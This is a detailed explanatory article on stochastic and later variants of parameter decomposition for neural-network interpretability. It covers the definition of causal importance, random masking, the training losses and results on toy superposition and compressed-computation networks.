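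If the subcomponents add up to the target model's weights, setting every importance to 1 is always valid, because the box shrinks to the single point where nothing is ablated. The minimality requirement is therefore that the importances be as low as possible while remaining valid, which makes the box as large as possible. How low one subcomponent's importance can go depends on how far the others may be ablated, so importances generally have to be worked out together.

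Bushnaq and colleagues took part of this idea from singular learning theory, which measures how many different settings of a network's weights give the same behaviour over all its data. SPD checks each input separately for ways the weights can change without changing the output. The theory concerns small changes to the weights, but SPD counts a subcomponent as fully unimportant only if the output stays the same as its mask is lowered all the way to zero.

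The definition requires only approximate equality and sets no threshold, so importance depends on how much error in the output the researcher tolerates. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues note that subcomponents affect the output to varying degrees, but their predictor sorts them mostly into important and unimportant. They suggest predicting a cut-off for each subcomponent instead, so that one decomposition could give either a short, rough account of the computation or a longer, more accurate one.

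An importance between 0 and 1 indicates how far a subcomponent can be scaled down without changing the output, not what share of the output it supplies. For example, if y = min(2a, 1) and one subcomponent supplies a = 1, halving the subcomponent leaves y at 1, but any further reduction lowers y. Its importance is therefore 0.5, even though removing it completely reduces y to 0.

### Why partial removals and all combinations count

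Testing only complete removal can miss an effect that appears in between. Let

y = ReLU(a) − 2 × ReLU(a − ½) + ReLU(a − 1),

with a subcomponent that supplies a = 1. The output is 0 when the subcomponent is whole and 0 when it is gone, but with a mask of ½ it is ½. The output starts to change as soon as the mask drops below 1, so the importance is 1.

A test that only removes all supposedly unimportant subcomponents together is also too weak, and it can favour the wrong decomposition. For example, a network that returns every two-dimensional input unchanged can be split most simply into two pieces, one for each axis. A more elaborate split has six pieces. Four of them each return the part of the input that lies along one line, at 0°, 45°, 90° or 135°. These four add up to twice the correct matrix, so two filler pieces subtract the excess, one along each axis.

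If the input is (1, 0), the 0° piece alone gives the right output, and so do all six pieces together. But with only the 0° and 45° pieces on, the output is (1.5, 0.5), which is too long and points in the wrong direction. The table shows how many pieces count as important under each test.

| Split and test | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two pieces, either test | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
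| Six pieces, joint removal only | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Six pieces, every combination | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

If pieces are only removed jointly, the six-piece split looks better than the simple one, and adding more lines would let more inputs be covered by one piece each. When every combination of removals counts, the six-piece split looks much worse. Bushnaq and colleagues give this as the main reason parameter decomposition should not suffer from feature splitting.

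The requirement also stops the masks from performing computation that the network should perform. Suppose the target model squares a number x between 0 and 1. A piece that only copies its input could imitate this if its mask were always equal to x, because multiplying the copy by the mask gives x². The predictor would then be doing the squaring. Under SPD's definition, an importance of x allows every mask from x to 1, so the imitation fails because its output could be anything from x² to x.

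APD's developers made this argument in the comments on Apollo Research's post *attribution based parameter decomposition*. They required the output to stay the same along every path on which masks only decrease, from the full network to the one with only its active components. Together, these paths fill the box. They argued that if a decomposition approximately passes this test, the function that chooses the masks can be arbitrarily expressive. The argument matters for VPD, whose predictor is larger than its target model, but its strength depends on how well the box is tested.

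Another reason Bushnaq and colleagues require all combinations is that explanations of single inputs should still hold when they are combined. Suppose one set of components is important on one input and another set is important on a second input. Components that are important only on the second input are unimportant on the first, so they can be left on there. The network made from both sets should therefore work on both inputs. Without this property, researchers could explain a thousand inputs separately and still not know how the network behaves when the components from all the explanations are present together.

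### Subcomponents that cancel

Let y = a − b, where one subcomponent supplies a = 1 and another supplies b = 1. With masks m₁ and m₂, the output is m₁ − m₂, which stays at zero only when the masks are equal. Removing both subcomponents therefore leaves the output at zero. But the masks vary independently, so both have to stay at 1, and Bushnaq and colleagues count both subcomponents as important.

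This result depends on treating the two as separate. If they were halves of one parameter component, they would share a mask m. The output would then be m − m = 0 for every value of m, and the component would be completely unimportant. SPD and VPD train subcomponents before grouping them, so both use the stricter version, in which each subcomponent has its own mask. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that this is stricter than necessary and say it is unclear whether that causes substantial problems in practice.

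### Subcomponents that can replace each other

The network y = min(a + b, 1), which misled APD's gradients, is harder for the definition. With a = b = 1, the masked output is min(m₁ + m₂, 1). It is lowest when both masks are at their minimum, so the importances are valid whenever

g₁ + g₂ ≥ 1.

The definition correctly rules out an importance of zero for both subcomponents, which a test that removed only one at a time would have allowed. But it doesn't determine which subcomponent is needed. The pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½) are all valid, and in each, lowering one number requires raising the other.

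SPD's training objective breaks the tie. Its minimality penalty adds up g to the power p over all subcomponents, and the researcher chooses p.

| p | Penalty for (1, 0) | Penalty for (½, ½) | Favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.41 | (1, 0) |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | neither |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | (½, ½) |

With p = 0.5, the penalty is still the same for (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the choice between the two subcomponents is arbitrary. An importance of 0 here means that the network works without the subcomponent as long as the other one remains intact.

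Bushnaq and colleagues report that the penalty works even when p is above 1, which would normally favour spreading one large value over several small ones. They explain that splitting a necessary subcomponent in two doubles the penalty, whatever p is, because the network needs both halves and each has an importance of about 1. This explanation doesn't extend to redundant subcomponents, because p = 2 does favour spreading importance between them, as the table shows.

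### Subcomponents whose effect is suppressed

A subcomponent can write strongly into its own layer and still have an importance of zero. In the pentagon network, for example, the ReLU erases what the subcomponent for an opposite feature writes. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore measure a subcomponent's activation separately, as the inner product of the incoming activations with v, times the length of u. They expect superposition to produce many more activations without causal importance than with it.

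One subcomponent in the language model responds mainly to verbs. In the sentence "I'd like to do something like this", its activation is 19.1 on the first "like" and 12.7 on "do", and its importance is 1 on both. On the second "like", which is not a verb, its activation is 2.9 and its importance is 0.

A subcomponent's importance also depends on what suppresses its effect. If a ReLU erases the effect at every permitted mask, the subcomponent is unimportant. If another subcomponent happens to write the opposite amount, the two cancel and both are important. If a later subcomponent reads what the first one wrote and subtracts it, only the later one is important. The later one has to stay fully unmasked in case the first is on, while the first can take any mask because the later one removes whatever it writes.

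### Comparison with activations, gradients and single removals

Other common measures give different results for the examples so far. In the table, activation is the amount a subcomponent supplies, and gradient attribution is that amount times the slope of the output.

| Network | Activation | Gradient attribution | Change in output from removing one alone | Causal importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
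| y = a − b, a = b = 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 and −1 | 1 for either | 1 and 1 |
| y = min(a + b, 1), a = b = 1 | 1 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 0 for either | at least 1 in total |
| y = ReLU(a − 5), a = 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| y = min(2a, 1), a = 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

APD's developers said in the comments on *attribution based parameter decomposition* that they had tried replacing gradients with the effects of removing components one by one. They noticed little difference, in tests mostly on their hand-coded network. Another commenter had found the two measures almost identical in larger models. This is some evidence that gradients often estimate single removals well, but the two measures can agree and both be wrong, as they are for min(a + b, 1).

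### Causal dependence and self-repair

The philosopher David Lewis gave a counterfactual account of causation, in which one event causally depends on another if the first would not have happened without the second. The corresponding test for a subcomponent is to remove it, leave everything else in place, and see whether the output changes.

If removing a subcomponent changes the output, its importance must be above zero, because zero importance means it can be removed without changing the output. But a subcomponent can also be causally important for an output that does not causally depend on it. Bushnaq and colleagues point to self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate when an earlier part is missing.

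A small network shows how this can happen. One subcomponent supplies 1, and a backup makes up any shortfall:

y = m₁ + m₂ × ReLU(1 − m₁)

When the backup is intact (m₂ = 1), the output is 1 whatever happens to the first subcomponent, so it does not depend on that subcomponent in Lewis's sense. If both masks can fall below 1, the output can drop, so at least one of the two subcomponents must have an importance of exactly 1.

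The natural choice is to call the first subcomponent important and the backup unimportant, but the definition also permits the reverse, even though the backup writes nothing when the network is intact. The minimality penalty is the same for both choices, for any p. Self-repair is therefore another case in which ablation shows that the network needs one of two subcomponents but doesn't show which one.

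### Causal mediation analysis

Causal mediation analysis estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate variable, called a mediator. Researchers studying neural networks usually choose the possible mediators in advance, such as neurons or attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer). They then change one and measure the effect on the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe SPD as a way to find a good set of mediators. Unlike most such work, SPD intervenes on weights and learns the directions along which to intervene. Some earlier methods also learned masks, but they usually learned one mask for a whole set of inputs, over units fixed beforehand. They also used the learned masks directly as the ablations, whereas SPD's learned importances only set the range from which it draws masks.

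Importances are harder to interpret on their own when the units are learned. Researchers can all test the same attention head and compare results, but SPD trains its subcomponents so that few of them are important on each input. A low count is therefore partly a result of this training, and it is evidence about the network only if the decomposition also passes the other tests.

### From "cannot be ablated" to "used"

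Bushnaq and colleagues call a subcomponent "necessary" or "used" on an input if it cannot be ablated there without affecting the output. Their argument has the following steps:

1. A network consists of mechanisms, and on any one input it uses only some of them, or uses some much more than others.
2. If the network does not use certain parts of its weights on an input, then scaling those parts down, in any combination and by any amount, leaves the output unchanged.
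3. So if scaling down a group of parts changes the output, the network uses at least one of them.
4. If no permitted combination of ablations changes the output, the parts it ablates are not used.

The paper assumes the first step, but adds that this requires first accepting that such mechanisms exist in networks beyond toy models. Cases like the ReLU that erases a subcomponent's effect support the second step more directly.

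The third step follows from the second, but it supports less than it may seem to. If removing a single subcomponent changes the output, the network uses that subcomponent, but if the output changes only when a group is removed, we know just that the network uses something in the group. The definition therefore gives a clear answer for cancelling subcomponents but leaves a choice for redundant ones.

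The fourth step does not follow from the others, and it changes what "used" means. In min(a + b, 1), both subcomponents take part in the computation when the network runs normally. Giving one of them an importance of zero is reasonable if "used" means "needed, given what else is guaranteed to be there", but the step is false if "used" means "took part in producing the output".

### The objection that removals are not truly causal

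Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, adopted SPD's definition but noted that ablations are "not truly causal", because parts of the model interact. They cited a 2021 paper by Covert, Lundberg and Lee on explaining models by removing things. They gave the point only one sentence, but listed a better definition for interacting features as future work. They also acknowledged that the evidence for their own decompositions came largely from ablations.

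One reading of the objection is that a part has no single effect of its own. In min(a + b, 1), for example, the effect of removing a depends on whether b is present. This is a serious problem for any method that removes parts one at a time and reports the result as each part's contribution. SPD's definition avoids much of this problem by requiring the output to stay about the same under all permitted combinations of ablations. The definition cannot divide responsibility between interacting subcomponents, but it does not need to if researchers read importance only as a limit on how much each subcomponent can be ablated.

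The objection can also mean that an ablated network is a different network, so its behaviour may be weak evidence about the original. Christensen and Smith give the example of an attention layer in which every subcomponent that computes the attention scores has an importance of zero. The layer still runs, but all the scores become zero and each token attends equally to every token available to it. This shows that equal attention is good enough for this input, not that the layer does nothing. For this reason, they did not compare the size of their decomposition with the results of pruning, which deletes parts of a network permanently.

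Bushnaq and colleagues see an advantage in ablating weights, because researchers who replace activations must choose a replacement value, such as zero, an average or a random value. SPD avoids that choice, but reducing a weight to zero is also a choice of reference point, and the attention example shows that zero weights can still have an effect.

Interactions also cause a problem if the definition is taken literally. Suppose a network has 10,000 circuits that an input does not need, and each randomly adds either +0.001 or −0.001 to the output. Their sum is typically around 0.1, which may be an acceptable error. But removing only the negative ones would shift the output by about 5. If the permitted error is 0.2, about 9,600 of the circuits would have to count as important, although none of them does anything useful.

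Bushnaq and colleagues discuss the same kind of case and conclude that requiring the output to stay the same under every possible mask is too strict. In their view, such circuits are somewhat involved in computing the output, and a description that leaves them out is mostly, but not completely, faithful to the mechanism. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness to require, but they suggest considering which ablations people would realistically perform when studying or editing a model, and on which data. For example, someone who removes a model's knowledge of biology needs the remaining subcomponents to keep working on other subjects, but is very unlikely to choose a set of removals that matches the random noise on one input.

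## Learning causal importance by random masking

The definition of causal importance covers infinitely many combinations of masks, so nobody can check it by running the network on all of them. Instead, SPD trains small networks to predict the importances and tests the predictions on random masks. It starts the subcomponents and their predictors from random values and trains them together.

### One training step

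Each step uses a batch of 4,096 inputs for the superposition models in the SPD paper and 2,048 for the others. SPD runs the target model on the batch and keeps its outputs, which the masked networks must match. It also keeps the activations that enter each weight matrix.

For each subcomponent uvᵀ, SPD takes the inner product of these activations with v. Bushnaq and colleagues call the result the inner activation, h. If the activations are (2, 1) and v = (1, 2), then h = 4.

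Every subcomponent has its own predictor, which receives only h. In most runs, the predictor has one hidden layer of 16 units with the GELU activation, a smooth version of the ReLU. The three-layer model needed predictors with 128 units. Its 3,000 predictors have about 1.2 million parameters in total, more than ten times the number of weights they help decompose.

A predictor's raw output can be any number, so SPD passes it through a hard sigmoid, which changes anything below 0 to 0 and anything above 1 to 1, and leaves values in between as they are. The result is the predicted importance g. An ordinary sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped curve, approaches 0 and 1 but never reaches them, so it could not mark a subcomponent as completely unimportant.

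SPD then draws a random number r for each subcomponent on each input, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely, and computes the mask m = g + (1 − g) × r. For g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the mask is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the subcomponent above has u = (3, 1), this mask changes its output from (12, 4) to (7.2, 2.4). A subcomponent with an importance of 0 has a mask equal to r, which averages 0.5.

SPD then carries out the masked runs, compares their outputs with the target model's, and adjusts the subcomponents and the predictors to lower the sum of four losses.

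### The four losses

The weight faithfulness loss trains the subcomponents to sum to the target model's weights. It is the only one of the four losses that does not depend on the input.

The stochastic reconstruction loss measures the error with every matrix masked:

(1/S) × Σₛ D( f(x | W′(rₛ)), f(x | W) )

Here D measures the difference between two outputs, and the sum runs over S sets of random masks. As S grows, the loss approaches the average error over all permitted masks. One set per step gives a noisy estimate, but the noise averages out over a training run. For the superposition models, 40,000 steps of 4,096 inputs give about 164 million sets of masks. Stefan Heimersheim, one of APD's developers, suggested training on an early version of this loss, which the group had previously used only to check decompositions.

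Because every subcomponent has a random mask at once, this loss is noisy. SPD therefore adds a layerwise reconstruction loss, which masks one of the L matrices at a time:

(1/(L × S)) × Σₗ Σₛ D( f(x | W¹, …, W′ˡ, …, Wᴸ), f(x | W) )

The loss that masks one matrix at a time still measures the error at the network's final output. It should not change which decomposition is best, because leaving the other matrices whole is the same as drawing r = 1 for all their subcomponents. In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report that using both reconstruction losses worked better than using either alone, because the two cover more varied ablations.

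The fourth loss is the minimality penalty, Σ gᵖ, without which the predictors could simply give every subcomponent an importance of 1. The total is

faithfulness + β₁ × stochastic + β₂ × layerwise + β₃ × minimality,

where the researcher chooses the three weights β.

### How gradients pass through random masks

Training a predictor in SPD requires calculating how the error would change if g changed slightly. A mask that comes straight from a random number generator has no slope with respect to g, so SPD uses a standard method called the reparametrisation trick. It draws r independently of g and then computes the mask from both. Once r is fixed, the mask is an ordinary function of g with a slope of 1 − r.

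Suppose a single subcomponent produces the whole output, which should be 1. With g = 0.2 and r = 0.5, the mask and the output are both 0.6, and the squared error is 0.16. Raising g to 0.21 raises the mask to 0.605 and lowers the error to about 0.156, so the error falls at a rate of about 0.4 per unit of g. If the minimality loss has p = 1 and a weight of 0.003, it rises at a rate of 0.003 per unit of g, so training increases g. If a later layer erased this subcomponent's effect, the error would not depend on g, and the minimality loss would slowly push g down to 0.

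A subcomponent with an importance of 0 still learns because it is almost always partly present, and its u and v receive a gradient in proportion to the mask. If it disturbs the output when partly present, training can change its directions until it no longer does. The gradient for g is proportional to 1 − r, so low draws of r mostly affect the predicted importance, while high draws mostly affect u and v.

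### The leaky sigmoids and the error in one of them

This process stops where the hard sigmoid is flat. If a predictor's raw output is −0.5, a small change leaves the importance at 0, so the predictor receives no gradient even when the masked runs show that the subcomponent is needed. Similarly, the minimality loss cannot lower a raw output of 3, because a small change leaves the importance at 1.

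Bushnaq and colleagues therefore used two versions of the function, each with a slope of 0.01 on one side of the range. The lower-leaky version, used for the masks, slopes below 0. They reasoned that a slightly negative mask would usually be harmless for a subcomponent with no influence on the output, but that scaling an influential one above 1 would change the output. The upper-leaky version, used for the minimality loss, slopes only above 1, because negative values in that loss would have removed the incentive to make the importances sparse.

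| Raw output | Hard sigmoid | Lower-leaky (SPD masks) | Upper-leaky (minimality loss) | VPD masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.02 | 1 |

The lower-leaky version was a mathematical error. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues reported that negative masks had made training unstable. In a toy model, some subcomponents had split when the minimality loss had too much weight, and most of this splitting disappeared when negative masks were ruled out.

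The pentagon network shows why the original reasoning can fail. The subcomponent that serves an opposite feature writes −0.81, which the ReLU turns into 0 for every mask from 0 to 1. With a mask of −1, the same subcomponent would write +0.81. The slightly negative bias could not fully cancel this, so an absent feature would appear in the output. A mask of −0.02 would do no harm here, but the leaky function has no lower limit, and a raw output of −100 gives an importance of −1.

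VPD computes the masks with the plain hard sigmoid, but it computes gradients as if the sigmoid had a slope of 0.01 below 0. This is called a straight-through estimator. VPD uses this slope only when the gradient would raise the importance, because otherwise the raw outputs could keep falling without limit.

### Why the masks must be random

A simpler method would use the importances themselves as masks, which would fully remove every unimportant subcomponent. The earlier six-piece split of the two-dimensional identity matrix (four projections onto lines and two fillers that correct the sum) would then look perfect.

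Take the input (1, 0), with an importance of 1 for the 0° piece and 0 for the rest:

| Piece | Output on (1, 0) | Importance as mask | Random mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| 45° | (½, ½) | 0 | r₁ |
| 90° | (0, 0) | 0 | r₂ |
| 135° | (½, −½) | 0 | r₃ |
| Horizontal filler | (−1, 0) | 0 | r₄ |
| Vertical filler | (0, 0) | 0 | r₅ |

If the importances are the masks, the output is exactly (1, 0). With random masks, the output differs from (1, 0) by

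( (r₁ + r₃)/2 − r₄, (r₁ − r₃)/2 ).

Both differences are zero on average, but individual draws vary. A number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, so the expected squares of the two differences are 1/8 and 1/24, which add to 1/6. The result is the same for any input of length 1 along any of the four lines.

The two-piece split, with one piece for each axis, has no error under random masks. On the input (1, 0), the vertical piece outputs zero whatever its mask is. On a diagonal input, both pieces are important, so both masks are 1.

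The six-piece split uses one fewer important piece on diagonal inputs. At the largest minimality weight in the SPD paper, 0.003, this lowers the loss by 0.003. But the squared error, averaged over the two outputs, is 1/12, or about 0.083, which raises the loss by almost 28 times as much. Raising the importances until the error disappeared would not help, because four or five pieces would then count as important on each of these inputs.

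The masks also have to be independent. If all five unimportant pieces shared one random number r, the outputs of the 45° and 135° pieces would add up to (r, 0) and the horizontal filler would cancel them with (−r, 0), so the six-piece split would pass this test for every r.

### The argument against feature splitting

Feature splitting occurs when a decomposition with more capacity breaks one unit into ever narrower ones. It is a known problem for transcoders, which approximate a layer using many units, only a few of which are active at a time. In the extreme, a transcoder could have a separate unit for every input in its training data.

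Similarly, the identity matrix could be split into projections onto more and more lines, with fillers to correct the sum. If the importances served as masks, adding lines would always help, because every input would lie closer to one of them. With random masks, adding lines increases the error. For n evenly spaced lines and two fillers, the expected squared error for an input of length 1 along one of the lines is (1/12) × (n/2) × (n/2 − 1).

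| Lines | Importances as masks: largest squared error with one piece, any direction | Random masks: expected squared error along a line |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.146 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.038 | 1.0 |
| 16 | 0.010 | 4.7 |

The error grows with the number of lines because more unimportant pieces respond to each input and the fillers have to cancel a larger surplus. Splitting the fillers into many small pieces would reduce the error, since independent draws partly cancel out, but with 16 lines it would still be at least 7/12, or about 0.58.

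In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues give a different reason why a linear map should not split. They argue that adding more subcomponents would prevent the subcomponents from summing to the original weights. This reason is insufficient by itself, because the filler pieces can correct almost any sum. In the VPD paper, they emphasise that subcomponents must be removable in any combination. This is the stronger argument, because it also rules out the fillers. Later measurements on a language model supported this argument's prediction.

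### Why p can be above 1

Methods that decompose activations often use a similar penalty, but they apply it to the size of each unit's activation and keep p at 1 or below, because a higher p would reward splitting units. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that SPD can use a higher p because splitting a needed subcomponent doubles its penalty. This assumes that the importances of both halves stay near 1, which requires the penalty to be small compared with the subcomponent's effect on the output.

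A p above 1 has a different drawback, which is that the pressure on an importance fades as it approaches 0, whereas p = 1 keeps the pressure constant. With p = 2, for example, the slope of g² is 2g. This may be why many importances in the three-layer model, which used p = 2, ended up just above 0. According to *SPD paper report*, the training logs that accompany the paper, the subcomponents with these importances had little influence on the masked runs. Counting every importance above 0 would make the decomposition look less sparse than it is, so later versions of the code use a higher threshold, such as 0.1, when plotting how often each subcomponent is active.

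VPD starts training with p at 2, which is much easier to optimise, and lowers it steadily to 0.4, passing 1 after 62.5% of the run. At 0.4, the penalty comes closer to counting the subcomponents whose importance is above 0.

### How capable the predictor should be

A predictor that receives only its own subcomponent's inner activation can be good enough. In the pentagon network, for example, each output depends on a single inner activation, h, of the second matrix. With columns of length 1 and a bias of −0.31, the output is ReLU(m × h − 0.31), where m is the mask. If h is at most 0.31, the output is 0 for every mask from 0 to 1, so the importance is 0. If h is larger, lowering the mask from 1 changes the output, so the importance is 1. The predictor therefore only has to learn a step from 0 to 1 at h = 0.31.

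The same design fails when importance depends on other subcomponents. In the network y = min(a + b, 1) with b = 1, the subcomponent that supplies b is needed if a = 0, but not if a = 1 and the other subcomponent stays intact. The predictor for b receives the same number in both cases, so it has to predict an importance of 1 in both to keep the output right. This overstates how many subcomponents the network needs when a = 1. Bushnaq and colleagues expected such overcounting if importance depends on later layers. Christensen and Smith designed a predictor for sequences, and VPD's shared predictor receives information from the whole network.

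Bushnaq and colleagues believe that SPD can use any predictor, however complex, because the predictor sets only the lower limit of each mask. The worry is that a more capable predictor might do part of the network's computation itself. Methods that decompose activations face a related worry, that the network may not really represent a feature if only a very complicated function can find it.

This protection is strong but incomplete, because the predictor still influences the average mask, which is (1 + g)/2. In the earlier example, a subcomponent copies a number x when the right answer is x². For x = 0.5, the copy is 0.5 and the right answer is 0.25, a squared error of 0.0625. With random masks, setting g = 0.25 minimizes the expected squared error at about 0.0156, so the predictor can remove three quarters of the error even though no subcomponent squares numbers.

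A decomposition with the right mechanism would have no error, so training should favor that decomposition if it can find it. However, an adversarial mask would be set to 1, which restores the full error of 0.0625, so the predictor cannot reduce the error here under adversarial masking.

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues report that without this protection, when they included the error with importances as masks in the training loss, they could trivially make it almost zero. This did not show that the decomposition had captured more of the network's computation. They still measure this error as a check, which is useful only because VPD does not train on it. They consider the stochastic loss harder to cheat, and the adversarial loss harder still.

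### Choosing the loss weights

In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues gave both reconstruction losses a weight of 1 in all the toy models. The main choice was β₃, the weight of the minimality loss.

| Toy model | β₃ | p | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superposition, 5 features | 0.003 | 1 | 40,000 |
| Superposition, 40 features | 0.0001 | 2 | 40,000 |
| Compressed computation, one layer | 0.00001 | 2 | 30,000 |
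| Two layers | 0.00001 | 2 | 50,000 |
| Three layers | 0.000005 | 2 | 200,000 |

The three-layer run had converged after about 70,000 steps. For the superposition models, the researchers expected many other values of p to work about as well.

A simple case shows what β₃ controls. Suppose a subcomponent adds an amount q to a network's only output, and training uses p = 1 and the stochastic reconstruction loss. Averaged over the random masks, the squared error is q² × (1 − g)²/3. Adding the penalty β₃ × g and minimising the total gives

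g = 1 − 1.5 × β₃/q²,

or 0 if this is negative. With q = 1 and β₃ = 0.003, the importance is 0.9955. At β₃ = 0.3 it falls to 0.55, even though the network needs the subcomponent just as much. The weight also sets a threshold below which an effect on the output no longer counts. At 0.003, training treats the subcomponent as completely unimportant if q is smaller than about 0.067.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest several ways to tell whether the reconstruction losses and the minimality loss are in balance:

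- The masked network should perform almost as well as the target model. For a language model, researchers can judge the gap by how much less training would have produced the same drop in performance.
- Inactive mechanisms in superposition still add a little interference to the output. Researchers can estimate its size, and the reconstruction losses should be no larger than this interference could explain.
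- The decomposition should recover any mechanisms that researchers already know. In a language model's embedding matrix, which turns tokens into activations, each token in the vocabulary should have its own mechanism. Researchers can also insert an identity matrix into the model and check whether SPD finds it as a single component of high rank.
- With all masks at 1, the subcomponents together should perform as well as the target model.
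- On most inputs, at least some importances should be 1. If they are not, β₃ is probably too high.

The known-mechanism check is the most informative of these, because a network can match the target model's output without using the same mechanisms. However, success on an inserted identity matrix does not guarantee success on mechanisms the model learned.

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues usually weight the adversarial and stochastic reconstruction losses at 0.5 each and tune the weight of the minimality loss against them. Too much weight on minimality makes the decomposition collapse and reproduce the output poorly, while too little leaves too many subcomponents active at once. They start the penalty on frequently used subcomponents at half the minimality weight. If this penalty's weight is too low, VPD tends to find fewer subcomponents, each mixing unrelated roles.

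The weight on matching the original matrices needs less careful tuning. They recommend raising it by factors of ten until the error with all masks at 1 is negligible, and in the language model experiment it reached ten million. Before the main training, they spent 400 steps adjusting only the subcomponents' vectors to match the original matrices. Because p falls during training, the number of active subcomponents starts high and drops steadily. Early in a run, the minimality loss therefore predicts the final number better than the current count does.

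## What the method recovers in toy models with known mechanisms

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on seven small networks. Each performs a task simple enough that the researchers could work out in advance most of the pieces a good decomposition should contain. Braun and colleagues had already tried APD on four of the seven, so the two methods can be compared directly on those four.

### Superposition networks

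Of the two simplest networks, one compresses 5 features into 2 dimensions and the other compresses 40 into 10. Both then reconstruct the features. Each feature is on 5% of the time, with a strength between 0 and 1. The expected decomposition has one subcomponent for each column of the first matrix, W, because the network uses a column only when its feature is on.

SPD found this decomposition in both networks, and the result did not depend on the random seed. In the smaller network, five of the 20 available subcomponents each came to represent one column, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing.

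Bushnaq and colleagues used two scores to measure how closely the subcomponents match W. For each column of W, they found the subcomponent whose corresponding column points in the most similar direction. The direction score (mean max cosine similarity) is the average cosine of the angle between each column of W and its best match. The length score (mean L2 ratio) is the average of the best match's length divided by the length of the column in W. If a column of W is (1, 0), a best match of (0.9, 0) has a direction score of 1 and a length score of 0.9, while a best match of (0.8, 0.6) has a direction score of 0.8 and a length score of 1.

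| Network | Direction, SPD | Length, SPD | Length, APD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.993 ± 0.002 | about 0.9 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.010 ± 0.007 | about 0.9 |
| 5 in 2, with identity matrix | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 0.992 ± 0.010 | not reported |
| 40 in 10, with identity matrix | 1.000 ± 0.000 | 1.031 ± 0.001 | not reported |

APD's components were about 10% too short in both networks without an identity matrix, probably partly because of APD's simplicity penalty. SPD has no such penalty, and its components' lengths were off by at most about 3%.

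A high direction score is much easier to reach in two dimensions than in ten. If the 20 subcomponents of the smallest network pointed in random directions, the best match for each column would score about 0.98 on average, because 20 random directions leave only small gaps in a plane. In ten dimensions, the best match among 200 random directions would score only about 0.75, so the score of 1.000 on the 40-feature network is the stronger result.

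Both scores use only the best match for each column, so they would not reveal surplus subcomponents or a subcomponent that represented several columns. For the 5-feature network, the paper's plots rule out both problems, because they show five subcomponents with one column each and nothing else of appreciable size.

The length score of 1.031 is slightly above the ideal of 1, whereas APD's is below it. The standard deviation is only 0.001, so the excess is systematic. If the subcomponents still add up to W, other subcomponents must cancel the excess. Bushnaq and colleagues consider errors of this size negligible.

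### An identity matrix in the middle

Two more networks have an identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, between the compression and the reconstruction. The output becomes ReLU(WᵀIWx + b), where I is 2-by-2 or 10-by-10. The extra matrix doesn't change what the network can compute, but is included to test whether SPD splits a linear map into more pieces than it needs.

The smaller network should decompose into 5 subcomponents for W and 2 for the identity matrix, and the larger one into 40 and 10. Each column of W should again have its own subcomponent, and the identity matrix needs as many as its rank. Nearly all of the identity matrix's subcomponents should be important whenever any feature is on, since every feature passes through the whole matrix.

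Giving the identity matrix one piece per feature as well would make every feature need all five pieces, compared with two in the simple split. Suppose the five features point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and each piece returns the part of its input that lies along one feature's direction. Each piece passes its own feature on at full strength, but the five pieces add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix. Scaling every piece down to 40% corrects the sum, but a feature's own piece then supplies only 40% of its signal, and the other four have to supply the remaining 60%.

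SPD found five subcomponents for the input features and two for the identity matrix in the smaller network, and 40 and 10 in the larger one. In the smaller network, the two identity subcomponents added up to the original matrix, though the individual directions of those two have no particular meaning. The remaining subcomponents were negligible.

APD, the older method, failed on these networks. Bushnaq and colleagues call them unmanageably difficult for it but give no scores for its attempts. This is the cleanest comparison between the methods because the way the researchers built the networks determines the right answer.

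### One hundred functions with fifty neurons

The compressed computation network receives 100 numbers, called features, and has to return x + ReLU(x) for each. Each feature is nonzero 1% of the time and lies between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix maps the features to a 1,000-dimensional vector, giving each feature its own random direction. The input matrix maps this vector to 50 neurons, each with a ReLU, and the output matrix maps their results back to 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection adds these results to the original vector, and the network reads the outputs along the same 100 directions.

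The residual connection carries x to the output, so the neurons only need to compute ReLU(x). If each neuron computed one function, the network could compute 50 functions perfectly but not the other 50. The trained network instead appeared to spread every function over several neurons.

Bushnaq and colleagues expected the input matrix to contain 100 mechanisms, one for each function. They were unsure whether the output matrix also contained one mechanism per function, each writing that function's result, or a single mechanism that copies the activations of all 50 neurons back into the larger space. Braun and colleagues had concluded from APD that the output matrix had one part per function.

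SPD found 100 subcomponents in the input matrix, each important for one function. In the output matrix it found 50, which seem to form a single block of rank 50. When one feature is on at a strength of 0.75, only one subcomponent of the input matrix is important, but many in the output matrix are.

The researchers checked the input matrix in more detail by comparing neuron contributions. A neuron's contribution to a function is the weight with which it reads that function's feature, multiplied by the weight with which it writes to that function's output. The researchers calculated these contributions for the whole target model, then again using one subcomponent of the input matrix at a time. The two sets matched closely for all 100 functions, so each subcomponent connects its feature to almost the same neurons, with almost the same weights, as the target model does. Both calculations use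 the whole output matrix, so they can't show whether SPD split that matrix correctly.

The number of subcomponents found in the input matrix is weaker evidence than it looks, because SPD had exactly 100 available per matrix for this network and so could not have found more than the expected number. It could have found fewer, or mixed several functions in one subcomponent, but it did neither. In the output matrix, it used 50 of the 100.

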